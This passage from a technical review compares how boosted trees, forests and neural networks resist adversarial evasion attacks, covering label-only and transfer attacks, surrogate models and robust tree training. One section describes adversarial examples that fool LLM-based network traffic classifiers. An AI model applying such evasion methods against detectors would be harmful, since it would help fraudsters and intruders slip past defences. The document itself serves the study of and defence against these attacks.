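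| MNIST 2 against 6 | 0.277 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.065 | 0.22 s | 29 s |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.24 s | 6 min |
| Web spam | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.05 s | 28 s |
| HIGGS | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.04 s | 52 min |

Across the study's nine datasets, the leaf-based search found perturbations that were on average at most 2.15 times as large as the exact minimum. On the ten-digit dataset, HopSkipJump's were more than eight times the minimum and the random search's were four times. For the slowest models, the exact averages cover 50 inputs instead of 500.

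So other attacks also make trees look more robust than they are, though attacks that estimate a gradient from small changes to the input fail most severely.

### Searching for a distance instead of a score

An attacker who receives only labels has even less to work with, because the label stays the same everywhere except at the boundary. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a quantity that this attacker can still reduce gradually. For each direction $\theta$ away from the original input $x_0$, it is the distance to the first point with a different label:

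$$g(\theta)=\min\Big\{\lambda>0:\ f\Big(x_0+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\Big)\neq y_0\Big\},$$

where $f$ gives the predicted label and $y_0$ is the original one.

In the toy detector, the boundary near (0.8, 0.5) is the line $x_1=0.6$. The shortest route to it has length 0.2. An attacker who moves at 30 degrees to that route crosses the boundary after 0.231, and one who moves at 45 degrees crosses it after 0.283. The label doesn't change until the attacker crosses the boundary, but the distance to the boundary shrinks smoothly as the direction turns toward the shortest route.

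An attacker can measure the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction using only the model's predicted labels. Once the attacker has found a misclassified point in that direction, testing the midpoint shows which half of the segment contains the label change, and ten tests narrow an interval of length 0.8 to less than 0.001. The attacker then tries slightly different random directions, estimates how the distance varies, and moves towards directions where it is shorter. This is gradient descent on the distance, and it doesn't require the model to have a gradient.

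Cheng and colleagues prove that the search converges if $g$ is smooth enough. The proof doesn't fully cover trees, because the boundary of a tree ensemble has corners, and the distance can jump when a line that hit a corner shifts and just misses it. The attack still worked on boosted trees. The table shows average L2 changes on the ten MNIST digits for a convolutional network with 99.5% accuracy and a LightGBM model with 98.1%. Each row shows the results at a different stopping point.

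| Model | Queries per image | Average L2 change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 22,940 | 1.19 |
| Network | 51,683 | 1.05 |
| Network | 126,486 | 1.01 |
| Boosted trees | 5,125 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | 11,858 | 0.56 |
| Boosted trees | 32,230 | 0.55 |

The boosted trees needed smaller changes, and the attack found them with fewer queries. Both sets of distances are upper limits on the smallest change that works, but the trees' are probably much further above that minimum. On the same network, Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack reached a distance of 0.99, 2% below the best label-only result. For trees, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh compared a later version of Cheng and colleagues' attack with the exact minimum, using a different boosted model of the ten digits. The attack needed an average L2 change of 1.20, while the exact minimum was 0.043, about 28 times smaller.

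Label-only attacks therefore seem to overstate the robustness of trees more than that of networks, at least on digits. The boosted trees still came out as easier to fool, and this bias makes that result more convincing. It also weakens Yang and colleagues' finding that a random forest withstood HopSkipJump better than ordinary networks on medical images.

*BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) attributes the error to local minima, where no small step helps although a closer evasion exists elsewhere. To reduce the error, its method runs several searches at once, drops the least promising ones and uses the results to choose new starting points. It found smaller changes that evade the model than existing attacks did, with about a tenth of the queries that many random restarts would take.

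*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a label-only attack fooled XGBoost and CatBoost, another boosting library, on more than 95% of inputs in each of five datasets. The attack fooled TabPFN, a neural network for tables, about as often. The paper doesn't report how large the changes were, so we can't tell from these rates whether any of the models is brittle. The attack also ranks features by how much they contribute to a prediction, which is hard to work out from labels alone.

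### What the missing gradient costs an attacker

Non-differentiability does little to protect trees from an attacker who has the whole model. It rules out the attack that needs the least computation, because trees have no equivalent of a neural network's backward pass. But on all nine datasets, the leaf-based search took less than half a second per input on 20 processor threads, and the changes it found were close to the smallest that could evade the model.

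An attacker who sees only the model's scores still needs a modest number of queries. Square Attack lowered XGBoost's robustness index to between 0.30 and 0.46 on the four security datasets with 150 queries per input. Estimating a gradient by slightly changing each of the 48 phishing features takes 49 queries per step, even on a smooth model where the estimate is useful. Random search on trees therefore doesn't take many more queries than the usual black-box attack on a network.

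An attacker who sees only the model's labels needs many more queries. Cheng and colleagues used between 5,000 and 32,000 per image on boosted trees, and getting close to the smallest change that works would probably take more. A fraudster who must submit thousands of trial payments to get one through is likely to attract attention. But this protection comes mainly from hiding the scores, which the owner of a neural network can also do. Cheng and colleagues' attack used more queries on the network than on the trees.

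## Transfer of adversarial examples between trees, linear models and networks

Submitting thousands of trial payments is conspicuous, but an attacker may not need to submit any. An attacker with data similar to the detector's can train their own model, called a surrogate, make adversarial examples that fool it, and send only those to the real detector. An example transfers if it also fools the detector.

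Zaman and Shahzad think that gradient-based attackers can reliably approximate the boundaries of smooth models but not those of trees. Transfer experiments test this belief. If small input changes computed on a smooth surrogate also fool a tree ensemble, then the lack of a gradient has not protected the ensemble, because the attacker has used the surrogate's gradient instead.

### What an attacker gets from a surrogate

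Suppose the target is the ten-pixel model, and the attacker fits a logistic regression to the same data as a surrogate. In the surrogate, more ink in any of the ten pixels makes the original label less likely, so FGSM with a budget of 0.03 raises all ten blank pixels to 0.03. If the target's thresholds are at 0.02, all ten pixels cross them, the target's score falls from 2.0 to −2.5, and the example transfers. If the thresholds are at 0.5, the score doesn't change. The attacker can use the surrogate to find which way to move each pixel, but how far to move it depends on the target's thresholds.

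Now suppose the surrogate has learned the right direction for only four of the pixels. The target's score stops at 0.2 and the attack fails, although raising a fifth pixel by the same 0.03 would have worked. When transfer fails, the target may be robust, or it may just have different weak points from the surrogate.

### Five models and a vote

Papernot and colleagues measured transfer between types of model in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, the paper that suggested non-differentiability might make trees robust. They trained five models on 50,000 MNIST images to recognise all ten digits: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. A sixth model combined the predictions of the five by vote. They made a set of adversarial examples on each of the five models, then tested all six models on every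 set and counted the misclassifications.

The paper used FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on the network and logistic regression. It also used FGSM on the nearest-neighbour classifier, after replacing the choice of the single closest training image with a smooth weighting of all of them. The attack on the support vector machine moved each image perpendicular to its class boundary. The paper's own leaf attack, used on the tree, looks for a nearby leaf with a different label.

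The tree was the easiest to fool, misclassifying 47.20% to 89.29% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model they came from, and 87.42% of those made using logistic regression. The convolutional network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying 0.82% to 38.27%. The voting ensemble misclassified up to 44.14%, even though fooling it usually requires fooling several models at once.

The tree's lack of a gradient clearly did not protect it from these examples. It is much less clear that the tree was more brittle than the network, because the examples differed greatly in size. Those made on the tree had an average L1 size of 1.05%, presumably as a share of the largest possible change, while the others averaged 11.5%. The attack on the tree has no setting that would make its changes larger. The network was therefore tested with much smaller changes than the tree was, so the two directions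 of transfer are not comparable.

The ranges also seem to include cases where a model was attacked with its own examples. Papernot and colleagues remark that examples made on logistic regression transferred better than those made on the network "except when targeting DNNs themselves", so their results must include the network attacked with its own examples. The 38.27% may come from this case, and the tree's 89.29% could likewise come from the tree's own examples. The 87.42% for logistic regression does not come from a model attacked with its own examples.

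The rates count every misclassified example, including images the model would have got wrong without any alteration. An ordinary convolutional network misclassifies about 1% of unaltered digits, so a rate of 0.82% probably means almost nothing transferred. A single tree usually misclassifies more than a tenth of unaltered digits, which is one reason not to extend the single-tree result to boosted trees. Boosted trees are far more accurate on these images, and they add up the outputs of many trees, so a wrong branch in one tree matters less.

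### Would random noise have done the same?

Papernot and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same size, which matters a lot for a tree. Suppose an image's path through the tree includes tests of ten blank pixels, each with a threshold just above 0. Noise that pushes each pixel up or down by 0.25 at random raises about half of the blank pixels, while the rest stay at 0 because they cannot go lower. The chance that all ten tests give the same result as before is 1 in 1,024, so the image almost always ends up in another leaf, often one for a different digit.

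A model that guessed among ten digits would be wrong 90% of the time, which is close to the tree's 87.42% error rate. The examples may therefore have sent the tree down arbitrary branches rather than exploited something it shared with logistic regression. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the support vector machine, which misclassified 91.43% of the same examples, because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel in a linear model. With 784 equally weighted pixels, changing every pixel in the harmful direction shifts the score about 28 times as much as random changes typically do.

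If random noise can make a tree misclassify inputs, the tree is still brittle, at least at a budget of 0.25. But the result would then be little evidence of whether trees and smooth models share weak points.

The difference in size also undermines the original remark about non-differentiability, which rested on weaker transfer between two trees than between two logistic regression models. The logistic regression examples came from FGSM with a budget of 0.3, while those for trees came from the leaf attack, which changes very few pixels. Smaller changes would be expected to transfer less, whether or not the models have gradients. (This doesn't explain the similar result for nearest-neighbour classifiers, where the attack was FGSM with the same budget of 0.3.)

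### Copying a tree from its labels

An attacker without training data can build a surrogate by querying the target. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 images, asked the target for their labels and trained a first surrogate. They then enlarged the set by moving each image a step of 0.1 in the direction to which the surrogate was most sensitive:

$$S_{\rho+1}=\{x+\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(J_f[O(x)]):x\in S_\rho\}\cup S_\rho,$$

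where $S_\rho$ is the set after $\rho$ rounds, $\lambda$ is the step, $O(x)$ is the target's label and $J_f$ holds the slopes of the surrogate's outputs. They labelled the new images by querying the target, retrained and repeated. The set doubles each round, so ten rounds take 102,400 queries. Sampling only 400 images per round after the first three reduced this to 3,600.

The table shows how often the surrogates gave the same label as the target on test images. Each range covers three versions of the method.

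| Target | Network as surrogate | Logistic regression as surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | 78–89% | 65–69% |
| Logistic regression | 82–89% | 72–84% |
| Support vector machine | 77–84% | 72–82% |
| Nearest neighbour | 82–86% | 71% |
| Decision tree | 49–63% | 34–42% |

Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree's non-differentiability could explain why the surrogates copied it poorly. This is doubtful, because the nearest-neighbour classifier has no gradient either, and the surrogates copied it about as well as they copied the network. A more likely reason is that a single tree is erratic. If steps of 0.1 often send an image to an unrelated leaf, many of the labels the surrogate learns from are close to noise.

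An attack can succeed even when the surrogate model is a poor copy of its target. The logistic regression whose adversarial examples fooled the tree 87.42% of the time was trained on the digits' true labels, not the tree's labels. Papernot and colleagues did train surrogates to copy commercial services, and fooled Amazon's model on 96.19% of images after 800 queries. But that model was a logistic regression, so this result doesn't concern trees.

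### Shared boundaries, shared features or sheer size

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) attacks a random forest with examples made on a convolutional network. It gives a common explanation of transfer, which is that models trained on similar data tend to divide up the input space in similar ways. If two models' decision boundaries nearly coincide, even an example that barely crosses one should often cross the other.

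The similarity between models could also be weaker than that. Two models may rely on the same predictive features, so that the same changes count against the original label in both, but have decision boundaries at different distances from the input. An attacker would then need to go well past the surrogate's boundary to be fairly sure of crossing the target's. If the changes are large enough, as they may have been for the 2016 tree, almost any change of that size would work, and the surrogate would not help.

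Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what determines transfer between smooth models. Let $\hat\ell$ be the surrogate's loss and $\ell$ the target's. If an attacker moves a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, measured by L2, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta\ell\approx\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\lVert\nabla\hat\ell\rVert_2}=\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_2\cos\theta,$$

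where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Transfer should work best when the target has a large gradient that points in nearly the same direction as the surrogate's. In their experiments on smooth models, closer alignment did go with better transfer.

For a tree ensemble, $\nabla\ell$ is zero almost everywhere, so the formula predicts that no attack transfers to it. This is wrong because the formula uses a linear approximation of the target's loss, which leaves out the jumps. Transfer to a tree ensemble depends on which thresholds the change crosses and how the score jumps at each one. Demontis and colleagues themselves warn against comparing gradient sizes between different learning algorithms, since the model with the larger gradient may not be more vulnerable.

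### Random forests on digits and on malware

Demontis and colleagues also attacked random forests, but only by transfer, because their attack needs a gradient. The targets were forests of 30 trees trained on MNIST 8s and 9s. The surrogates were linear models, support vector machines with an RBF kernel and small neural networks, all trained on different images from the target. The attacker never queried the target, and examples from most surrogates fooled the forests with small perturbations.

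They examined the trees to find out why. One node labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, about seven grey levels, which changed the tree's answer from a 9 to an 8. Demontis and colleagues say that tree learners choose thresholds from values in the data, but 0.002 is about halfway between the two darkest grey levels, 0 and 1/255. The threshold is so close to 0 that almost any nonzero pixel value crosses it.

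An L2 attack usually changes nearly every pixel. A budget of 1, spread evenly over 784 pixels, moves each one by 0.036, which is 18 times the distance from blank to that threshold. Demontis and colleagues argue that such an attack very probably changes at least one feature on every path. The same argument applies to random noise, so these results don't show that the surrogate's gradient pointed in an especially useful direction. Small changes computed without any knowledge of the forest were still enough to evade it.

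The forests were much more robust on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps whose features each record whether an app has some property, such as a permission. The attacker could add up to 30 of the 5,000 features and remove none. Demontis and colleagues explain that such an attack changes few features, so it is unlikely to affect all the trees. The binary features probably matter too, because a feature can only change from 0 to 1, which makes a threshold at 0.002 no easier to cross than one at 0.5.

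A forest's gradient is zero on both datasets, so it can't explain why the forest was easy to fool on one and hard to fool on the other. It is also uncertain how robust the malware forests were, because the attacker chose features that mattered to the surrogate. Someone who could read the forest's trees might have found 30 better features.

### Which surrogates work best

Demontis and colleagues trained two surrogates with each learning algorithm, one strongly regularised, with a penalty that keeps the model smooth, and one weakly regularised. In their evasion experiments, examples made on the smoother, simpler surrogate transferred better. A complex model's loss changes a lot when it is retrained on different data, so an attack on it can exploit a quirk that no other model has. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

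One-step FGSM often transfers to trees better than iterated PGD. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detection, FGSM examples crafted on a neural network fooled a random forest on 18.9% of inputs at a budget of 0.01, compared with 16.0% for PGD. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) found that FGSM transferred better in all 32 of their comparisons on classical models, and they suggest that PGD overfits to the surrogate. PGD did better on the surrogate itself, so FGSM's lead here isn't a sign of gradient masking.

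Whether robust surrogates produce adversarial examples that transfer better is less settled, and the evidence comes only from image networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that examples made on adversarially trained networks do transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds no clear relationship between a defended network's robustness and how well its examples transfer, but it used only ten networks, one from each tenth of a ranking of 68, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

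### A fall in accuracy that may not be transfer

Hsain and colleagues' results for a decision tree show how easy it is to overestimate transfer. They used VGG16, an image network, to make adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 photographs. They then converted these into histograms of oriented gradients, which count the directions of edges in small patches, and tested classifiers trained only on unaltered images. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the tree's accuracy fell from 35.2% to 20.8% under FGSM and 23.4% under PGD. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability does not depend on a model being differentiable throughout.

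But the altered images came from the tree's own training set, and trees partly memorise their training data. In cross-validation, where a model is tested on images held back from training, the tree scored only 23.4%. So PGD only lowered the tree's accuracy to its usual level on new images, and FGSM lowered it less than three points further. The nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate under FGSM (30.4%) than on new, unaltered images (26.9%). A little random noise might have caused much of the same drop by making the training images unfamiliar.

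### Both directions on tabular data

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adversarial examples transfer to and from boosted trees, using data on phishing pages, loans and intensive-care patients. The study compared XGBoost, a random forest, five conventional neural networks for tables, and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. The foundation models are large networks pre-trained on synthetic tables. They can classify new records without further training if the user supplies labelled examples alongside them.

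The attack had a budget of 0.5 and had to keep each record consistent with the rules of its dataset. It used gradients and then a genetic search on the networks, but could use only the search on the tree ensembles. The genetic search repeatedly varies and selects candidate inputs. Djilani and colleagues measured recall, the share of positive cases, such as phishing pages, that the target still classified correctly.

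The table shows how many percentage points of recall the targets lost, averaging the study's figures over the five conventional networks.

| Dataset | From networks to XGBoost | From networks to other networks | From XGBoost to networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans | 41 | 33 | 21 |
| Phishing pages | 31 | 29 | 12 |
| Intensive care | 13 | 8 | 6 |

On all three datasets, adversarial examples made on one network lowered XGBoost's recall more, on average, than they lowered that of other networks. This is the most direct evidence here that lacking a gradient gives boosted trees no special protection from transferred attacks. However, the gap is small on phishing pages, and individual results vary widely. On loans, XGBoost's recall fell from 67.9% on unchanged records to 10.2% on examples made on the VIME network, but only to 58.5% on examples made on the STG network. Attacking XGBoost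 directly brought its recall about as low as the VIME examples did, to 10.3%.

On the loan dataset, the direct attack reduced the random forest's recall to 27.5%, while adversarial examples transferred from VIME reduced it to 6.5%. The direct search must therefore have missed many evasions within the budget. On the other two datasets, the direct attack was more effective than transfer.

Examples made on the networks lowered XGBoost's recall roughly twice as much as examples made on XGBoost lowered the networks' recall, or more. The 2016 experiment had a similar imbalance, and its attacks were not equivalent either. The genetic search selects for small changes as well as misclassification, so its examples may lie just past the tree's decision boundary. Examples that a surrogate misclassifies with high confidence tend to transfer better.

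Adversarial examples didn't seem to transfer much better between models of the same kind either. Those made on the random forest lowered XGBoost's recall by 26 points on loans and 8 on intensive care, less than the average network's examples did, though they lowered it slightly more on phishing pages. If transfer depended mainly on similar boundaries, one might expect two tree ensembles to share more weak points. The attack on the forest was weaker, which may partly explain the result. On intensive care, the most damaging examples for XGBoost, other than its own, came from the two foundation models, which an attacker can use without training anything.

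Djilani and colleagues' attackers had an advantage because they built their surrogates from the same data as the targets. Recall under attack was 9.2% when the attacker's copy of TabPFN had all of the target's loan records, but 46.0% when it had only a tenth of them. A small sample was therefore much less useful to the attacker than in Demontis and colleagues' experiments on digits.

### Trees as surrogates for language models

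Adversarial examples made on tree ensembles can also transfer to other models. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, attacked language models that classify network traffic from a text description of its features. The attacker could change only features under the sender's control, such as the number of packets sent. Across eight combinations of dataset and language model, the average success rate was 50.5% for examples made on logistic regression, 50.1% for those made on XGBoost, and 49.6% for those made on a small neural network.

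On average, adversarial examples made with logistic regression fooled a completely different kind of classifier about as often as those made with XGBoost, but the results varied by target model and dataset. Against one language model on traffic from connected devices, XGBoost's examples succeeded 59.4% of the time and logistic regression's 40.4%. On an older dataset, another model was easier to fool with examples from logistic regression.

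Li ran PGD on XGBoost by estimating its gradient from changes of 0.001 in features scaled from 0 to 1. As with ZOO, most of the estimates were probably zero, so many features may have kept their starting values, which PGD picks at random within the budget. The results may therefore not show that all three surrogates had found the same predictive features.

Li compared the attack with random changes of the same budget, using one language model. On traffic from connected devices, examples guided by XGBoost succeeded 60.7% of the time and random changes 45.2%. On a second dataset, the rates were 12.6% and 8.9%. Guidance from XGBoost therefore helped, but random changes achieved at least 70% of the guided success rate. When Li rewrote the prompt in JSON, random changes did at least as well as guided ones.

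An attack that changed one feature at a time transferred much less. At each step it made the change that most worsened XGBoost's prediction, using moves large enough to cross thresholds, but it fooled language models on the connected-device traffic only 0.5% of the time on average. Li attributes the low rate to the attack exploiting details of XGBoost's boundary that other models don't share. The attack also changes far fewer features than PGD, which could matter as much if random changes to many features are already effective.

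The one-feature attack did transfer to LightGBM on a dataset where LightGBM and XGBoost gave the same label to 98% of inputs. It succeeded 63% of the time, as one would expect if their boundaries nearly coincided. Below that level, overall agreement is a poor predictor of transfer. The attack succeeded 1% of the time for a pair of models that agreed on 93% of inputs, but 20% of the time for a pair that agreed on 89%.

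The PGD examples also fooled LightGBM far more often than a conventional neural network, with success rates across five datasets of 7.5% to 47.8% for LightGBM and 0.9% to 22.2% for the network. Boosted trees may be more brittle, or LightGBM may just resemble the XGBoost surrogate more closely than the network does. Li favours the second explanation. Testing random changes on both models would help decide between the two, because random changes don't depend on a surrogate, but Li tried them only on a language model.

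## Training experiments: making trees robust without making them differentiable

Retraining boosted trees is a cleaner test of the effect of non-differentiability than comparing them with neural networks. The trees lack a useful gradient no matter how they are trained, so if a new training method makes them much harder to evade, non-differentiability can't be the cause of the improvement.

### Adversarial boosting

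Kantchelian and colleagues made an early attempt called adversarial boosting. Before growing each new tree, they ran their fast attack against the current model on all the training images of 2s and 6s. The attack could change up to 28 pixels by any amount, and it pushed the score as far as it could towards the wrong digit. They then fitted the next tree to both the original and altered images, all with their correct labels. The trees needed six levels instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate, but the final model had a test error of 0.20%, misclassifying one fewer image than the ordinary model.

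Measured by L0 distance, the retrained model was the hardest to evade of all the models compared, ahead of the RBF machine, but it became easier to evade by the other three distances. The solver never finished on this model, so the true L0 distances may be smaller and the size of the gain is uncertain. The losses on the other three distances are more certain, because the evasions found were already smaller than the ordinary model's exact minimums.

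A variant of the ten-pixel model shows how robustness can increase when measured by one distance and decrease when measured by the others. Suppose 100 stumps each test a different pixel, adding 0.02 if the pixel is below the threshold and −0.025 otherwise. A blank input still scores 2.0, but the attacker now has to change 45 pixels instead of five.

| Minimal change at the blank input | 10 pixels, thresholds at 0.5 | 100 pixels, thresholds at 0.01 |
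| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 5 | 45 |
| L1 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| L2 | 1.12 | 0.067 |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.01 |

An attacker limited only by L0 can change a pixel by any amount, so a threshold at 0.01 is no easier to cross than one at 0.5. Training against this attacker rewards a model for relying on many pixels, but not for keeping its thresholds away from the data. The example probably exaggerates what happened to the real model, whose thresholds may have been close to 0 before retraining.

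Chen and colleagues suggest another reason for the mixed result. Boosting never changes a tree after adding it to the model, so the early trees aren't trained on the adversarial images from later rounds and may remain a weak point. In a neural network, training can adjust every weight in response to each new adversarial example.

An experiment by Andriushchenko and Hein helps to separate the two explanations. They also trained boosted trees on a mixture of original and altered images, but their attack had an L-infinity budget. On images of 2s and 6s with a budget of 0.3, the exact robust error fell from 89.6% to 15.1%. Boosting can therefore benefit from adversarial examples when the training and test attacks match, and a mismatch between them probably explains most of the earlier failure. The fixed early trees could still matter, because the test error rose from 0.4% to 2.3% and the version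 that did best on held-out data had only six trees.

Rajhans and Khawarey used a lighter version in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They added Square Attack examples equal in number to a quarter of the training set and retrained XGBoost once, which lowered accuracy by 0.001. ZOO, the attack that estimates gradients, then worked slightly better than before, and the robustness index under it fell from 0.977 to 0.928. The researchers attribute this to a smoother gradient surface. But the retrained model is still a step function, so a more likely reason is that more of its thresholds lay within reach of ZOO's small changes to the input.

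### Choosing splits by their worst case

Chen and colleagues changed how a tree learner chooses its splits. Let $S$ be the ordinary score for splitting feature $j$ at threshold $\eta$. Their rule is

$$(j^*,\eta^*)=\arg\max_{j,\eta}\;\min_{\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} S\big(j,\eta,\{(x_i',y_i)\}\big).$$

The minimum is the worst score an attacker could cause by moving each training example at the node by up to $\epsilon$. The learner picks the split with the highest worst-case score. With $\epsilon=0$, this is the same as ordinary training.

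If a pixel is always either 0 or 1 in the training images, thresholds at 0.02 and 0.5 divide the images identically and have the same ordinary score. With $\epsilon=0.3$, an attacker can raise the pixel above 0.02 in every image where it is 0, which puts all the images on one side and makes that split useless. The attacker can't move the pixel across 0.5, so the second threshold keeps its full score and the training algorithm chooses it.

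Only examples within $\epsilon$ of the threshold can change sides. With $k$ such examples, there are $2^k$ possible arrangements, too many to check for every candidate split. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four: leaving the examples alone, moving them all left, moving them all right, and making them swap sides. This adds little computation, but it comes with no guarantee, because the true minimum may be lower than the lowest of these four scores.

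They built it into XGBoost and used Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method to measure the result. The ordinary and robust models in each row have the same number of trees, but some of the robust models are up to two levels deeper.

| Dataset | Average minimal L-infinity change, ordinary | Robust | Test error, ordinary | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 2 against 6 | 0.064 | 0.315 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
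| Breast cancer | 0.201 | 0.406 | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.047 | 0.114 | 22.7% | 21.4% |
| RNA sequences | 0.034 | 0.054 | 3.5% | 12.0% |
| ijcnn1 (22 features) | 0.031 | 0.037 | 2.0% | 4.1% |

The smallest change that fools the digit model became almost five times as large, with the same kind of trees and practically the same accuracy. On the last two datasets, the increase was small and accuracy fell considerably.

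This time the robustness did carry over to other distances. On the digits, the average minimal L1 change rose from 0.721 to 1.843 and the L2 change from 0.182 to 0.781, although the model was trained only against L-infinity attacks. Part of this gain is guaranteed, because the largest single change (L-infinity) is never more than the Euclidean length (L2), which is never more than the sum of the absolute changes (L1). An average L-infinity minimum of 0.315 therefore means the average L2 minimum must be at least 0.315, well above the ordinary model's 0.182. Training against L0 attacks gives no such guarantee for the other distances.

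Because the robust rule tends to produce simpler boundaries, Chen and colleagues also tested whether shallower trees would be as robust without it. Ordinary models for the ten digits remained much less robust however shallow the trees were. The rule also worked for random forests. On 2s and 6s, it raised the average minimum L-infinity change needed to alter a prediction from 0.121 to 0.341.

### Bounding the worst case tree by tree

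The max-min rule has a blind spot. When it scores a split in a new tree, it uses the earlier trees' outputs on unaltered examples, although an attacker would be changing those outputs too. Andriushchenko and Hein's method takes the earlier trees into account through the quick bound that they also use for checking models. For an input $x$ with label $y$ (+1 or −1), it is

$$\tilde G(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} y f_t(x+\delta),$$

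where $f_t$ is the output of tree $t$. Each minimum is easy to find, because it is the worst leaf that the altered input can reach in that tree.

In the toy detector, take the input (0.8, 0.5) and a budget of 0.15. The attacker can't bring $x_1$ below 0.6 but can lower $x_2$ to 0.35, so the worst output is +0.3 for the first tree and −0.2 for the second. The total is +0.1, which proves that no change within the budget evades the detector. With a budget of 0.25, the attacker can reach the first tree's −0.5 leaf, so the total drops to −0.7 and the proof fails.

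To add a tree $f$, the method tries to minimise

$$\sum_i \exp\Big(-\tilde G(x_i,y_i)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} y_i f(x_i+\delta)\Big).$$

The exponential loss gives most weight to training examples that an attacker can already flip, or nearly can. The learner builds the tree split by split. When it considers a threshold, it counts every example within $\epsilon$ of it as falling on whichever side is worse for that example's label. For a fixed threshold, finding the best leaf values is then a convex problem, so any local minimum is global. The learner then prunes the tree where necessary so that each new tree lowers the bound on the training loss.

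The next table gives exact robust errors for trees of depth 4 under four kinds of training. The last column shows the change in test error from ordinary training to training on the bound.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary | Adversarial examples | Max-min splits | Tree-by-tree bound | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 2 against 6, 0.3 | 89.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |
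| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 81.0% | 27.0% | 13.1% | 6.6% | 0.7% → 0.7% |
| Sandals against sneakers, 0.1 | 99.8% | 14.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 1.7% → 3.6% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 55.2% | 46.8% | 40.3% | 35.7% | 22.7% → 27.3% |
| 30 limit against 70 limit, 8/255 | 31.4% | 26.7% | 28.8% | 20.9% | 14.2% → 13.8% |
| 100 limit against roadworks, 8/255 | 6.0% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% → 2.6% |

The robust errors of the four models for 2s and 6s run from 3.8% to 89.6%, although all four are equally non-differentiable.

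### Where the thresholds moved

In Andriushchenko and Hein's histograms for 2s and 6s, training on the bound did move the thresholds, from near 0 and 1 to mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Those limits follow from the attacker's budget. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't raise a blank pixel above 0.3 or lower a fully inked one below 0.7, and so can't push most pixels across a threshold between those values. The model trained on adversarial examples fell in between, with many thresholds still near 0 and 1, which fits its robust error of 15.1%.

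Training moved the thresholds only far enough to resist perturbations within the training budget. For robust stumps on digits, that budget was 0.3, and the exact minimal perturbation was usually just above it. A slightly larger perturbation might therefore fool the model on far more images than the robust errors at 0.3 suggest.

Robust training also changed which features the models used. The robust breast-cancer model tested texture, area and radius much less often than the ordinary one, and the robust digit models relied more on pixels near the border of the image. The thresholds are therefore only part of the explanation, though probably the larger part on digits.

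### Robust trees and certified networks

Certified robust error counts every input that the model misclassifies or for which a checker can't rule out an evasion within the budget. It is an upper limit on the robust error, and it allows trees to be compared with networks regardless of the strength of an attack. Andriushchenko and Hein made such a comparison in 2019, using published results for convolutional networks trained to be certifiable.

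*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives more recent figures for networks. Its method, AD-CERT, trains a network partly to imitate another that has learned from adversarial examples. The paper also lists SortNet, a network designed so that its output can never change by more than its input does. Each table cell gives the error on unaltered images, then the certified error.

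| Model | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust boosted trees, 2019 | 2.68%, 12.46% | 58.46%, 74.69% |
| Best network in the 2019 comparison | 1.66%, 8.05% | 50.51%, 67.96% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 1.15%, 6.02% | 46.31%, 64.16% |
| SortNet | 1.54%, 6.60% | 45.16%, 59.61% |

The trees' 12.46% comes from an exact solver, which slightly favors them in the comparison. Their quick bound of 15.8% is more comparable to the networks' figures. Even so, the trees were competitive in 2019. They beat several certified networks on MNIST, and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, their 23.17% beat the 30.70% of the best network compared.

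Networks have since widened their lead on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the tree figures are seven years old and newer tree methods might do better on the same images. Part of that lead has little to do with attacks. The trees recognise photographs poorly even without an attack, because they test individual pixels and have no built-in tolerance for an object that moves within the picture. But they also lose more under attack. Of the CIFAR-10 photographs each model classified correctly, 61% remained certifiably correct for the trees, 65% for the best 2019 network, 67% for AD-CERT and 74% for SortNet. These networks have usable gradients, yet they can guarantee more correct classifications on these images than the robust trees.

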